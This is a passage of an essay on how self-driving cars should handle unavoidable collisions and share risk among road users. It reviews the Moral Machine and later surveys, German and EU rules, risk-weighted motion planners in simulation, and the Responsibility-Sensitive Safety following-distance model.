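The case for protecting occupants depends on how buyers would behave. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, tested this in six online surveys of US residents, with samples of 182 to 451 people. In the first, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer for the most moral programming was 85. Approval of sacrificing the passenger fell to 23 per cent when it would save only one pedestrian.

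Participants were much less willing to own such a car. When one survey asked them to imagine riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people outside. They also disliked regulation. In the final survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law might be necessary to get people into cars that would sacrifice their passengers, but could increase deaths overall by delaying a safer technology.

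The surveys are limited evidence for that conclusion. The researchers recruited participants on a paid-task website, so the sample was not necessarily representative, and participants were predicting their own behaviour with a product that none of them could buy. The questions also made them think about being sacrificed, which buyers may not do in a showroom. The researchers cautioned that opinion might change. The surveys also measured willingness to buy a car, whereas a robotaxi passenger pays for one trip and doesn't choose the software.

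Three years later, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported a much larger study. Visitors to a website saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. Each session had 13 scenarios, which varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were inside the car. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

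Each scenario varied several factors at once, so the researchers used a statistical method, conjoint analysis, to estimate the effect of each one. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, so in a straight choice between the two they spared the young about three times in four. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers, or for staying on course, were weak.

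The researchers also sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their users' answers. The preference for the young was weakest in a cluster that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and strongest in one made up largely of Latin American countries. Users in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would therefore need different software in some neighbouring countries.

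### Can a forced choice justify a rule?

The Moral Machine did not let people answer that a car should treat possible victims equally. Bigman and Gray (2020) offered that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to choose which kind of person a car should kill, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men. The other group could also choose to have the car treat the two equally, and 97.9 per cent did so. Most people in this second group chose equality for age as well. The exception was the number of lives, where saving more people remained the most popular answer.

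Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied to this critique by objecting that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. They argued that an equally accurate third option would have been a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had already run a second study in which all the options mentioned killing. For half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, though large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex, fitness and status.

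The reply also included new data from 585,531 Moral Machine users. After playing, they had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, and could put any slider in the middle to indicate equality. They still favoured saving the young, the larger group and people crossing legally. The most common position for sex, fitness and social status was the middle, although users had tended to save higher-status characters in the game. This is better evidence than the game alone, but each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices.

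Both methods find support for saving more people and little support for weighing sex, fitness or status, but their results differ on age. Even a stable majority would not settle what the rule should be. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the game made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well show a racial bias, and nobody would take that as a reason to program it. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but they claim that a government that refuses to favour children should be ready to explain its decision when a car kills a child.

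The scenarios also left out uncertainty, which is most of what makes the engineering problem hard. Users of the game knew for certain who everybody was and who would die. A car's planning software can only estimate both, and a preference between deaths that are certain doesn't translate directly into a preference between a 20 per cent risk to one person and a 10 per cent risk to three.

### What the experts thought

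Surveys of the public leave out the people who write the code. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 specialists, of whom 33 had worked directly on autonomous vehicles and three were regulators. The interviewers described two cases. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian on the pavement. They then changed the details, for example by adding people or making one of them a child, to see what would change each expert's mind.

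Thirteen experts kept their view in both cases, eight changed it in both, and eight changed it in only one. Another eleven wavered without settling on a new view, and six would not really answer. One of those six objected that a car always has more than two options and should distribute risk according to several principles.

Seventeen experts gave the number of lives at stake as a reason. Ten put the rules of the road first, and ten considered who was responsible for the danger. Five wanted to know whether the people were good or bad, and one of those five asked how much each person would be missed. Only three insisted on protecting the occupant regardless of the details.

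Some of the reasons were practical. One expert would steer towards a single person because a group's movements are harder to predict. Another suspected that a car driven into a crowd would not hit everyone with the same force, which would make it less obvious how to compare the harm to the crowd with the harm to one person.

These figures don't show how common each view is among experts, because the researchers recruited partly through personal referrals, almost everyone they interviewed worked in a Western country, and different people heard different follow-up questions. The interviews do show that experts disagree. Some would have the car consider a person's character, which German and EU law forbid.

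### What lawmakers decided

Of the German panel's 20 rules, rule 9 deals most directly with victims. It bans any distinction based on age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The rule also bars people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who don't. In rule 8, the panel warned that nobody can program a true choice between lives in a way that is beyond ethical question. A programmer has to write a general rule beforehand, without the details of the moment that a court can consider when deciding whether to excuse a driver.

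The German parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Under the act, as Kirchmair translates it, a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life above other interests, and it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims. A 2022 decree added that the vehicle may not rank the protection of people outside below that of its occupants. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative said in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

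The European Commission adopted very similar wording that year in Annex II of its regulation. Point 2.1.1.1 forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and point 2.1.1.2 is equivalent to the Mercedes rule. Point 2.1.2 adds that the car's strategy "should" take into account the vulnerability of the road users involved.

| Question | German panel, 2017 | German act and decree, 2021–22 | EU regulation, 2022 |
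|---|---|---|---|
| Does human life come before property? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May the car weigh personal traits? | No | No | No |
| May it put its occupants first? | Not by sacrificing uninvolved people | No | No |
| May it aim for fewer victims? | Perhaps, but without "offsetting" them | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Should it consider vulnerability in a dilemma? | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Yes |

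### May the car count heads?

The EU wording on personal characteristics probably allows a car to consider how many people each path would endanger. Being one of three people is not a personal characteristic, since it depends on where others are standing. The Commission also tells manufacturers to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, and a path that endangers fewer people will often do that. But Annex II does not require the car to count people, so a manufacturer whose vehicles always brake in lane when they have no clear escape could argue that it complies too.

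In Germany the answer is less certain, because the constitution takes precedence over the act. Kirchmair reports that most German legal scholars read the guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on trading some lives for others. The panel refused to accept that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but its members could not agree on whether the case is different when everyone involved is already in danger.

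That distinction would change the answer for the robotaxi. If the fourth pedestrian is on the pavement, only the swerve endangers them, and rule 9 forbids it. If all four are crossing the road and the car can reach only the left or the right half of the carriageway, all are already at risk, and some of the panel would let the car head for the side with one person. The EU regulation doesn't make this distinction, because it compares people inside the vehicle with people outside, but not one bystander with another.

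Kirchmair argues that the talk of "offsetting" lives comes from the wrong example. Shooting down an airliner kills its passengers deliberately and almost certainly, whereas a swerving car changes people's risk of being killed. This is a good reason to doubt that the airliner judgment settles the matter for cars, but it doesn't remove the objection to offsetting lives. A company that runs the same program in thousands of cars can expect it to kill some people who would otherwise have lived, even if it can't predict who they will be.

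The rule against ranking outsiders below occupants can be read two ways when the car carries passengers. Suppose a car with three people aboard must hit either a wall or a pedestrian. A planner that gives everyone equal weight may choose the pedestrian. Its maker could say this follows the rule, because the pedestrian counted as much as each passenger. The pedestrian's family could answer that the car killed a bystander to save its customers, which the rule was meant to prevent. If the car is empty, as robotaxis often are, there is no conflict, and it should hit the wall.

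### Is frailty a vulnerability or a personal characteristic?

Suppose the car must hit one of two pedestrians, and one is a frail man of eighty who is much more likely to die if hit. Point 2.1.2 seems to favour sparing him because he is more vulnerable, but point 2.1.1.1 seems to forbid it because age and frailty are characteristics of a person.

The two points are consistent if "vulnerability" refers to the kind of road user. Elsewhere in Annex II, the Commission gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, which suggests that it meant people not enclosed by a vehicle. On that reading, a car may be programmed to hit another car rather than a cyclist, but not to choose between two pedestrians by age or health. The wording also supports this reading, since the ban uses "shall" and the vulnerability clause only "should". The German panel's ban on distinctions of "physical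 constitution" would cover frailty more clearly.

The line is less clear for a wheelchair user. A disability is a personal characteristic, but the Commission also lists wheelchair users among the types of road user that the software must recognise, alongside motorcycles and scooters. A manufacturer could defend giving extra weight to a person in a wheelchair because the chair affects how fast they can get out of the way, but it could just as easily defend treating them like any other pedestrian.

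Software could also break the rule without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers train a model to predict injuries from impact speed, body height and walking pace. No input is labelled "age", but a short person is probably a child and a slow one is often old, so the planner would weigh age through *h*. To comply, the company would have to limit *h* to inputs such as impact speed and type of road user, and accept somewhat worse predictions of harm. An approval authority would need to check the model's inputs, because a written rule against "using age" would not reveal the problem. Kirchmair judged in 2023 that software might soon count the people on each path, but that predicting who would suffer life-threatening injuries was probably much further off. Whether software may use the head count is therefore the more pressing question.

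A car can still take more care around frail people before a dilemma arises. Slowing down for an old man at the kerb does not make other pedestrians less safe.

### How would anyone know that a car had made such a choice?

Awad and colleagues say it is extremely hard to estimate how often dilemmas arise, even for human drivers. Drivers who die can't report one, and survivors may not have realised they had a choice. The researchers add that society needs an agreed rule however rare dilemmas are, though rarity does affect how much effort the rule deserves.

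EU law requires an autonomous vehicle to log collisions, emergency manoeuvres and intentional departures from its lane, but not the paths its planner rejected. An investigator could learn from the required entries that a car swerved and hit someone on the pavement, but not whether it had detected three other people and selected a path that would hit one person instead.

To show that a car had chosen between victims, an investigator would have to establish that another path was physically possible, that the software had detected people on both paths, and that their presence decided which path it took. The company's data might establish all three for a modular system, but the third could be impossible to establish for an end-to-end network.

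## How should the car share out risk in ordinary driving?

A robotaxi could run for years without meeting a dilemma case, but it shifts small risks between people on every trip. Suppose it is driving with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Keeping further left makes it less likely to hit the cyclist but more likely to touch the lorry, which would hurt its passenger far more than the lorry driver. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) introduces the problem with a similar case. Every position in the lane shares out the risk in some way, and the car has no reason to brake hard because nothing has gone wrong. Its speed also shifts risk, since driving faster past a row of parked vans saves the passenger a few seconds but increases the risk to anyone who steps out.

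### Probability times harm

Each term in the sum for dilemma cases, the probability of hitting a person times the harm, is what engineers call that person's risk:

risk = *p* × *H*

In ordinary driving *p* is tiny and the car has time to change it.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the best-known planner built on this formula, developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The planner estimates *p* with a neural network that forecasts where each road user will go. For each future moment, the forecast gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of less likely ones around it. The software then calculates how much of that spread falls where the car would be. This covers uncertainty about what other people will do, but not errors in detecting them.

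*H* runs from 0, for no injury, to 1, for the worst possible. The team fitted it to American crash records, using the chance of a serious injury as the measure. The main input is the sudden change in a person's speed:

Δ*v* = (other party's mass ÷ combined mass) × relative speed

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ))

The constants come from the crash data, and *c*ₐ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. If a two-tonne robotaxi at 50 km/h hits a cyclist travelling in the same direction at 18 km/h, and the bicycle and rider together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 31 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. Unprotected road users have their own set of constants. The model leaves out age and sex, and German and EU law would not allow it to include them.

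A path lasts several seconds, so it has many values of *p* × *H* for each person. The planner keeps only the highest, because adding them up would count one near miss many times.

### Two paths past a cyclist

In this invented example, a robotaxi with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist on a one-way street, with an empty lorry parked on the far side. Path A passes close to the cyclist, while Path B swings wide and passes close to the lorry. The figures are risks per million passes.

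| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Path B | 6 | 8 | 14 | 8 |

A planner that minimises total risk takes path A, because 13 is less than 14, while one that minimises the greatest risk to any one person takes path B, because 8 is less than 12. Both choices are defensible. Over millions of passes, path A does slightly less harm, but nearly all of it falls on cyclists, who get nothing from the trip. On path B, the passenger carries slightly more than half the risk.

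The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which might lower both figures at the price of some delay.

### How the Munich planner chooses

The planner generates many candidate paths and calculates the risk to every road user on each one. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity. If anyone's risk on a path exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, the path drops to a lower level, and the planner uses it only if nothing better is available. From the best available level, the planner picks the path with the lowest value on its cost function, drives the first small part of it and repeats the process.

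For valid paths, the cost adds up risk, discomfort and lost progress. If no path is valid, the planner ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk. The risk part is itself a weighted sum:

risk cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × (worst harm)^γ − *w*₁ × average of (*r* × risk)

The average risk stands for the total, and the second term penalises inequality, by comparing every pair of road users. The third is meant to protect the worst-off, with γ as a scaling constant. The last term reduces the weight of a person who is responsible for the danger, where *r* is that person's share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1. (The 2022 paper misprints this term so that it cancels the first one. Geisslinger's thesis has the version above.)

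Unlike the rule in the invented example, the worst-off term uses only harm and ignores probability. Suppose the cyclist's risk of 12 per million on path A is a 20-in-a-million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6, and the risk of 6 per million on path B is a 10-in-a-million chance of the same injury. The worst harm is then 0.6 on both paths, so the term favors neither. The planner would probably still choose path B because of the equality term. The two people's risks differ by 11 on path A and by 2 on path B, so the equality term outweighs path B's slightly higher total if its weight is more than about an eighteenth of the weight given to average risk.

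Ignoring probability can also increase expected harm. Geisslinger gives an example in which one option is certain to injure two people, with severities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the other gives each of them an even chance of an injury of 1.0. The worst-off term favours the first option because its worst injury is less severe, although its total expected harm is higher (1.1 against 1.0).

The ceiling is the most novel part of the design, since it could replace many specific rules. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, the car came up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a ceiling, the planner accepted more risk the further its speed fell below the target, and it overtook. With a ceiling of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter without needing a specific rule about scooters. This worked only because the planner looked two seconds ahead, as one second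 was too short to assess the overtaking manoeuvre properly.

A lower ceiling did not always make driving safer, either. Geisslinger added ceilings to a planner that otherwise ignored risk. A ceiling of 100 per million cut the average risk from 108 to 71 per million, but a ceiling of 1 per million cut it only to 86. Tightening the ceiling from 100 to 10 made moderate risks rarer but the most serious ones more common. Combining the ceiling with the full risk cost cut the averages by a factor of three to four.

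### What happened in simulation

The team ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from Europe, the United States and China, some recorded from real traffic and some deliberately made dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one with no explicit risk term. In the 2022 tests, with equal weights, the highest risks to vulnerable road users were much lower than under the selfish planner. But the harm in the simulated crashes was similar, and the team noted that there were few crashes.

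Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights taken from a survey and also tested some of the principles individually. The figures below are total harm scores across all the simulated crashes.

| Planner | Car's occupants | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
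| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

With the survey weights, the planner did less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish planner did, while harm to the car's occupants rose by about 6 per cent. This is a good trade-off, but minimising total risk alone did almost as well for vulnerable road users and slightly better overall, so the extra principles added little. Most of the improvement came from taking risk into account at all. Protecting only the worst-off was nearly as bad as ignoring risk.

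These scores can't predict injuries on real roads because the other road users followed fixed tracks and never reacted to the car. A vehicle might drive slowly into the back of the car when a real driver would have braked. For the same reason, the team left the responsibility term out of every test.

### Two later designs

The Munich planner uses only the car's own forecasts, which is a weakness because a cyclist may not know that a robotaxi is about to pull out, even if the robotaxi's software rates the gap as almost certainly safe. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, therefore calculate each risk from both the car's point of view and the other person's, including how unsure that person is about the car's next move. They also criticise the Munich team for overlooking differences in how badly each party would be hurt. That seems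 unfair, since the Munich harm formula already gives the lighter party the larger change in speed.

They tested three versions in 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions and the rest involved merging or highway traffic. An "egoistic" car minimised risk from its own point of view, an "altruistic" one minimised risk from everyone else's, and a "collective" one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car took on 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic car did worst overall, because it put itself in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer.

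At one T-junction the collective car let another vehicle pass before turning left, whereas the egoistic car went first. When merging, the collective car took a narrow gap if other drivers could easily predict its movements and waited for a wider one if they couldn't. Driving this way reduced the distance it covered at the T-junctions by about 1 per cent.

The percentages describe calculated risk, not crashes. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were (low, moderate or high), because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles did not react in these simulations either.

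*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) applies the same principles during training instead of in a formula that runs on the road. Its system, EthicAR, uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The system earns reward for progress, speed and smoothness, while a separate score measures risk, using the Munich team's terms for average risk, equality and worst harm. Training aims for the highest reward that keeps the accumulated risk score under a set limit. If the score exceeds the limit, the penalty on risk rises. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the system replays them more often than uneventful ones.

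Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's published recordings and tested it on 75 others. Under the strictest limit, the average risk score for other people was 0.071 when training limited everyone's risk and 0.099 when it limited only the car's own. A standard system trained with no risk limit scored 0.398. The car's own risk was also lowest when training limited everyone's risk, at 0.029, compared with 0.041 when it limited only the car's and 0.082 for the standard system. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others protects the car too. That held under two of their three limits, but under the loosest one the car was safer when training limited only its own risk. With 75 test scenes and widely varying results, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

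In one test scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard system and two cut-down versions of EthicAR tried to squeeze past. The full version stayed behind, although its cost function gave cyclists no priority. The training software helped it learn this by assuming perfect perception and calculating the risk to cyclists and pedestrians from their recorded future movements, with some random error added. A car on the road has to predict those movements.

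### Who should set the weights?

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the Munich planner. Two of its objections, as summarised by Tolksdorf and colleagues, are that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The invented example shows such a conflict. Weighting the principles resolves it, but choosing the weights is then the moral decision, and the 2022 paper left that choice to a future "social consensus".

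Geisslinger tried to find one by asking visitors to a website nine questions, each a choice between two ways of distributing risk between two strangers. In a sample question, the first option gave one person an 80 per cent chance of an injury of severity 0.6 and the other no risk. The second gave one person a 70 per cent chance of an injury of severity 0.4 and the other a 20 per cent chance of an injury of severity 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the answer shows whether someone cares more about equality or about avoiding the worst injury. Averaged over 247 people, the weights were 53.5 per cent for total risk, 34.7 per cent for the worst-off and 11.7 per cent for equality.

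Most of the participants were German men in their twenties, many recruited through LinkedIn. The weights they gave the worst-off varied by about 85 percentage points, so the average may be a compromise that hardly anyone chose.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) put a simpler question to a better sample. They asked 1,807 people, representative of German adults up to age 69, to position a self-driving car between two other road users. They told participants that the middle position made a collision least likely and that any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even when they imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves. In a follow-up, 92 per cent correctly said that the middle was safest for them, so most had probably accepted the extra risk knowingly.

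This is more generous than the answers Bonnefon and colleagues got about cars that would sacrifice their passengers. People may accept a slightly higher risk for the sake of others even if they would refuse certain death, though accepting an imagined risk has no consequences for them. Opinion may also vary less between countries than the Moral Machine results suggested. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) found very similar preferences among almost 11,000 people in eight countries.

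Krügel and Uhl suggest training cars on the judgments of the people affected, perhaps collected by popular vote. They argue that imposing a risk is fair if those who bear it have agreed to it, and that people judge more impartially beforehand than at the wheel. Still, a majority can agree to a rule that puts most of the risk on a minority, such as cyclists in many cities. Geisslinger and colleagues also raise the possibility of letting each user choose. This is harder to defend because the passenger would be setting the cyclist's risk.

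German and EU rules already forbid giving people outside the car less weight than its occupants. Within that limit, the simulations suggest that the exact mix matters less than whether everyone's risk counts fully. A regulator could require cars to count everyone's risk fully, and cap the risk to any one person, without settling the philosophical argument about equality.

### Should a person at fault bear more of the risk?

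The responsibility term is the most contentious part of the Munich planner. The software works out everywhere a road user could legally and physically go. If a collision would happen outside that area, for example because a cyclist has run a red light, the software treats the cyclist as responsible and gives their risk less weight. It also assigns drivers of motor vehicles a small share of responsibility however they behave, because their vehicles are heavy and more dangerous.

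Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair to people who follow the rules, and that it discourages pedestrians from relying on the car to stop when they step out. They kept *r* below 1 so that the car would never ignore anyone. In his thesis, Geisslinger warns that if the deduction ever outgrew the other terms, the planner would try to increase the risk to the person at fault, which amounts to punishment. Tying the deduction to *w*₁ prevents this.

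The discount for rule-breaking does not solve the problem of how to judge fault. The team concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for their life, and software can't tell them apart. A small child who runs into the road is also breaking a rule, and so is a cyclist who swerves around broken glass. Nobody has settled how large *r* should be for any offence. The allowance for heavy vehicles is easier to defend because it doesn't require judging anyone's conduct. There is little reason to use the discount for rule-breaking on public roads until someone has tested it with road users who react.

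### Small errors, different choices

In the invented example, path A has the lower total risk by only one in a million. If the true harm to cyclists is 20 per cent higher than the model estimates, path A's total becomes 15.4 in a million and path B's 15.2, so the planner should have taken path B. If the software then discounts the cyclist's risk by 5 per cent for a minor offence, path A again has the lower total. The worst-off rule is steadier here, because it picks path B unless the true harm to cyclists is less than two thirds of the estimate.

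Errors of this size are likely. A model fitted to American crashes may be wrong for a city with lighter cars and more bicycles. The Munich team found that their data would have biased the planner against front-seat passengers, and corrected for it by treating impacts on the left and right sides alike. An error like that would bias every car in a fleet in the same direction. Companies should therefore program the car to slow down or wait when a plausible change in *H* would reverse the planner's choice.

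### Does any robotaxi drive this way?

No operator of driverless vehicles is publicly known to use a planner that shares out risk by stated ethical principles. TUM (2023) reported that its researchers had validated their algorithm only in simulation and planned to try it on a research vehicle called EDGAR.

Krügel and Uhl describe patents in which Google, and later Waymo, set out how a car could multiply the size of each risk by its probability and add up the results, counting risks to pedestrians as well as to itself. Another Google patent, from 2014, describes how a car could adjust its position in the lane, moving away from a lorry even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other side, and leaving more room for vulnerable road users. These patents show that the companies considered such methods, but not that their cars use them. Any planner that trades clearance against delay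 shares out risk, whether or not its engineers chose the shares.

An outsider would struggle to tell how a car shares out risk by watching it drive. Geisslinger found that the paths of his selfish and ethical planners hardly differed in any single scenario, even though the selfish one did more than twice as much harm to vulnerable road users across all the scenarios. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes a separate layer of software that scores the paths of an existing planner, with an adjustable weight for each road user and a penalty for leaving anyone out. A regulator with access to a company's logs could use similar software, or could simply compare how much room the cars leave for cyclists and for lorries over thousands of passes.

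## What should the car assume about other people on the road?

Planners that share out risk rely on forecasts of what other people will do. A forecast can give the odds that the driver ahead will brake hard, but someone still has to decide which unlikely actions the car must be ready for. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy highway, where nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will swerve into it. A car required to be absolutely safe could therefore never drive on the road. But a car programmed to assume that everyone will behave well could follow a lorry at a distance of five metres, and would run into it the first time the lorry braked for a dog.

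Human drivers prepare for only some of what others might do. They allow for the car ahead braking, but not for it suddenly reversing at speed. Negligence law requires them to take "reasonable care" and leaves courts to decide what that means, but an autonomous car's software needs it defined in numbers.

### Five rules and a following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed a set of such numbers and rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a safety guarantee that engineers could prove in advance, because counting crashes takes too long and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

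RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't hit the vehicle in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, do so.

The first rule gives a minimum following distance:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

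For example, two cars might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front one brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for the 0.5 seconds it takes to respond, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres before braking and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres.

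When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes is by induction. The car is safe when it sets off, and each time the gap becomes too short, the required response ends the danger before the cars can touch. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to prove formally that RSS prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind the other.

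Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a similar formula for sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The car works out its response to each neighbour separately and then obeys the strictest limit, so it doesn't have to calculate a response to all of them at once. Their example for the third rule is a car stuck in a junction. A driver with a green light must still brake for it if there is enough room to stop.

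### The numbers carry the judgement

The proof holds for any values, but the gap depends heavily on which ones the company picks.

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 56.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

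A company can therefore almost halve its following distance by promising firmer braking, without changing the formula or breaking any rule. But the proof no longer holds if the car can't brake as hard as promised. A car that keeps a 22-metre gap but can brake at only 4 m/s² could hit the stopped car in front at about 44 km/h.

The company can test its own car's brakes but not those of the car ahead, so it has to assume a value for *B*. A high value covers nearly every car but leaves a gap that other drivers will keep moving into. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what any driver, human or robotic, may expect of others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related point that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

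IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering body IEEE, lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a given set of scenarios. One example, from the working group's slides in *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), is the hardest braking to expect from the car ahead. Developers who follow the standard also have to decide how fast a pedestrian might move. It applies to any safety model, not just RSS.

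It helps much less in judging whether the developer decided well. IEEE's separate 2024 guide, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, offers methods for choosing and validating values, and for updating them as a scene changes. According to IEEE's working group, the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Its stated scope also does not include a duty to publish the values. An amendment approved in 2025 adds to the standard but leaves those exclusions in place. If companies had to disclose their values to regulators, regulators could quickly compare two fleets' assumptions about braking.

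### A blameless car can still hit people

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to make the required response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no crashes if everyone always responded as required. But people run red lights and step out without looking, and a car that obeys RSS can still hit them.

In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian is standing at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume the pedestrian will wait, so it may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. A cautious human driver who noticed the pedestrian looking at a phone might have slowed down anyway.

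In some crashes, none of the vehicles that collide is responsible. For example, a car follows another at a safe distance. The car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind, unable to swerve because of traffic beside it, hits that vehicle. The car behind is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was also keeping a safe distance.

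RSS's fifth rule is a partial answer. It requires the car to compensate for other people's mistakes if it can do so without endangering anyone else, but only once the situation is dangerous. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), points out that RSS does not explicitly deal with unavoidable collisions, although the car will still do something in them. He argues that the car owes care even to a person who has broken the rules, and should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them without involving a third party.

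Blame is a suitable test for a court deciding who pays, but a regulator trying to reduce injuries needs to ask whether the car could reasonably have prevented the crash, whoever caused it.

### How fast past a parked van?

This difference matters most when people are hidden from view. As in low sun, the car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. The table compares an automated vehicle under the European Commission's assumptions (in effect, a delay of 0.25 seconds, then braking at 6 m/s²) with a driver who brakes equally hard after a one-second delay.

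| Clear distance ahead | Top speed, automated vehicle | Top speed, driver who takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 51 km/h | 38 km/h |
| 12 m | 38 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 8 m | 30 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 5 m | 23 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 3 m | 17 km/h | 9 km/h |

Because an automated vehicle reacts more quickly than a human driver, it can travel faster with the same margin of safety. A company can use this advantage to shorten trips, reduce injuries, or do some of each, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

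These figures suit a blind bend or a stationary obstacle. Beside a row of parked vehicles, someone can step out at any distance, and what matters is how long they take to reach the car's path. The worst case is a person who would get there just as the car does. To be able to stop for them, the car must travel no faster than

top speed = 2 × 6 m/s² × (time to cross the gap − 0.25 s)

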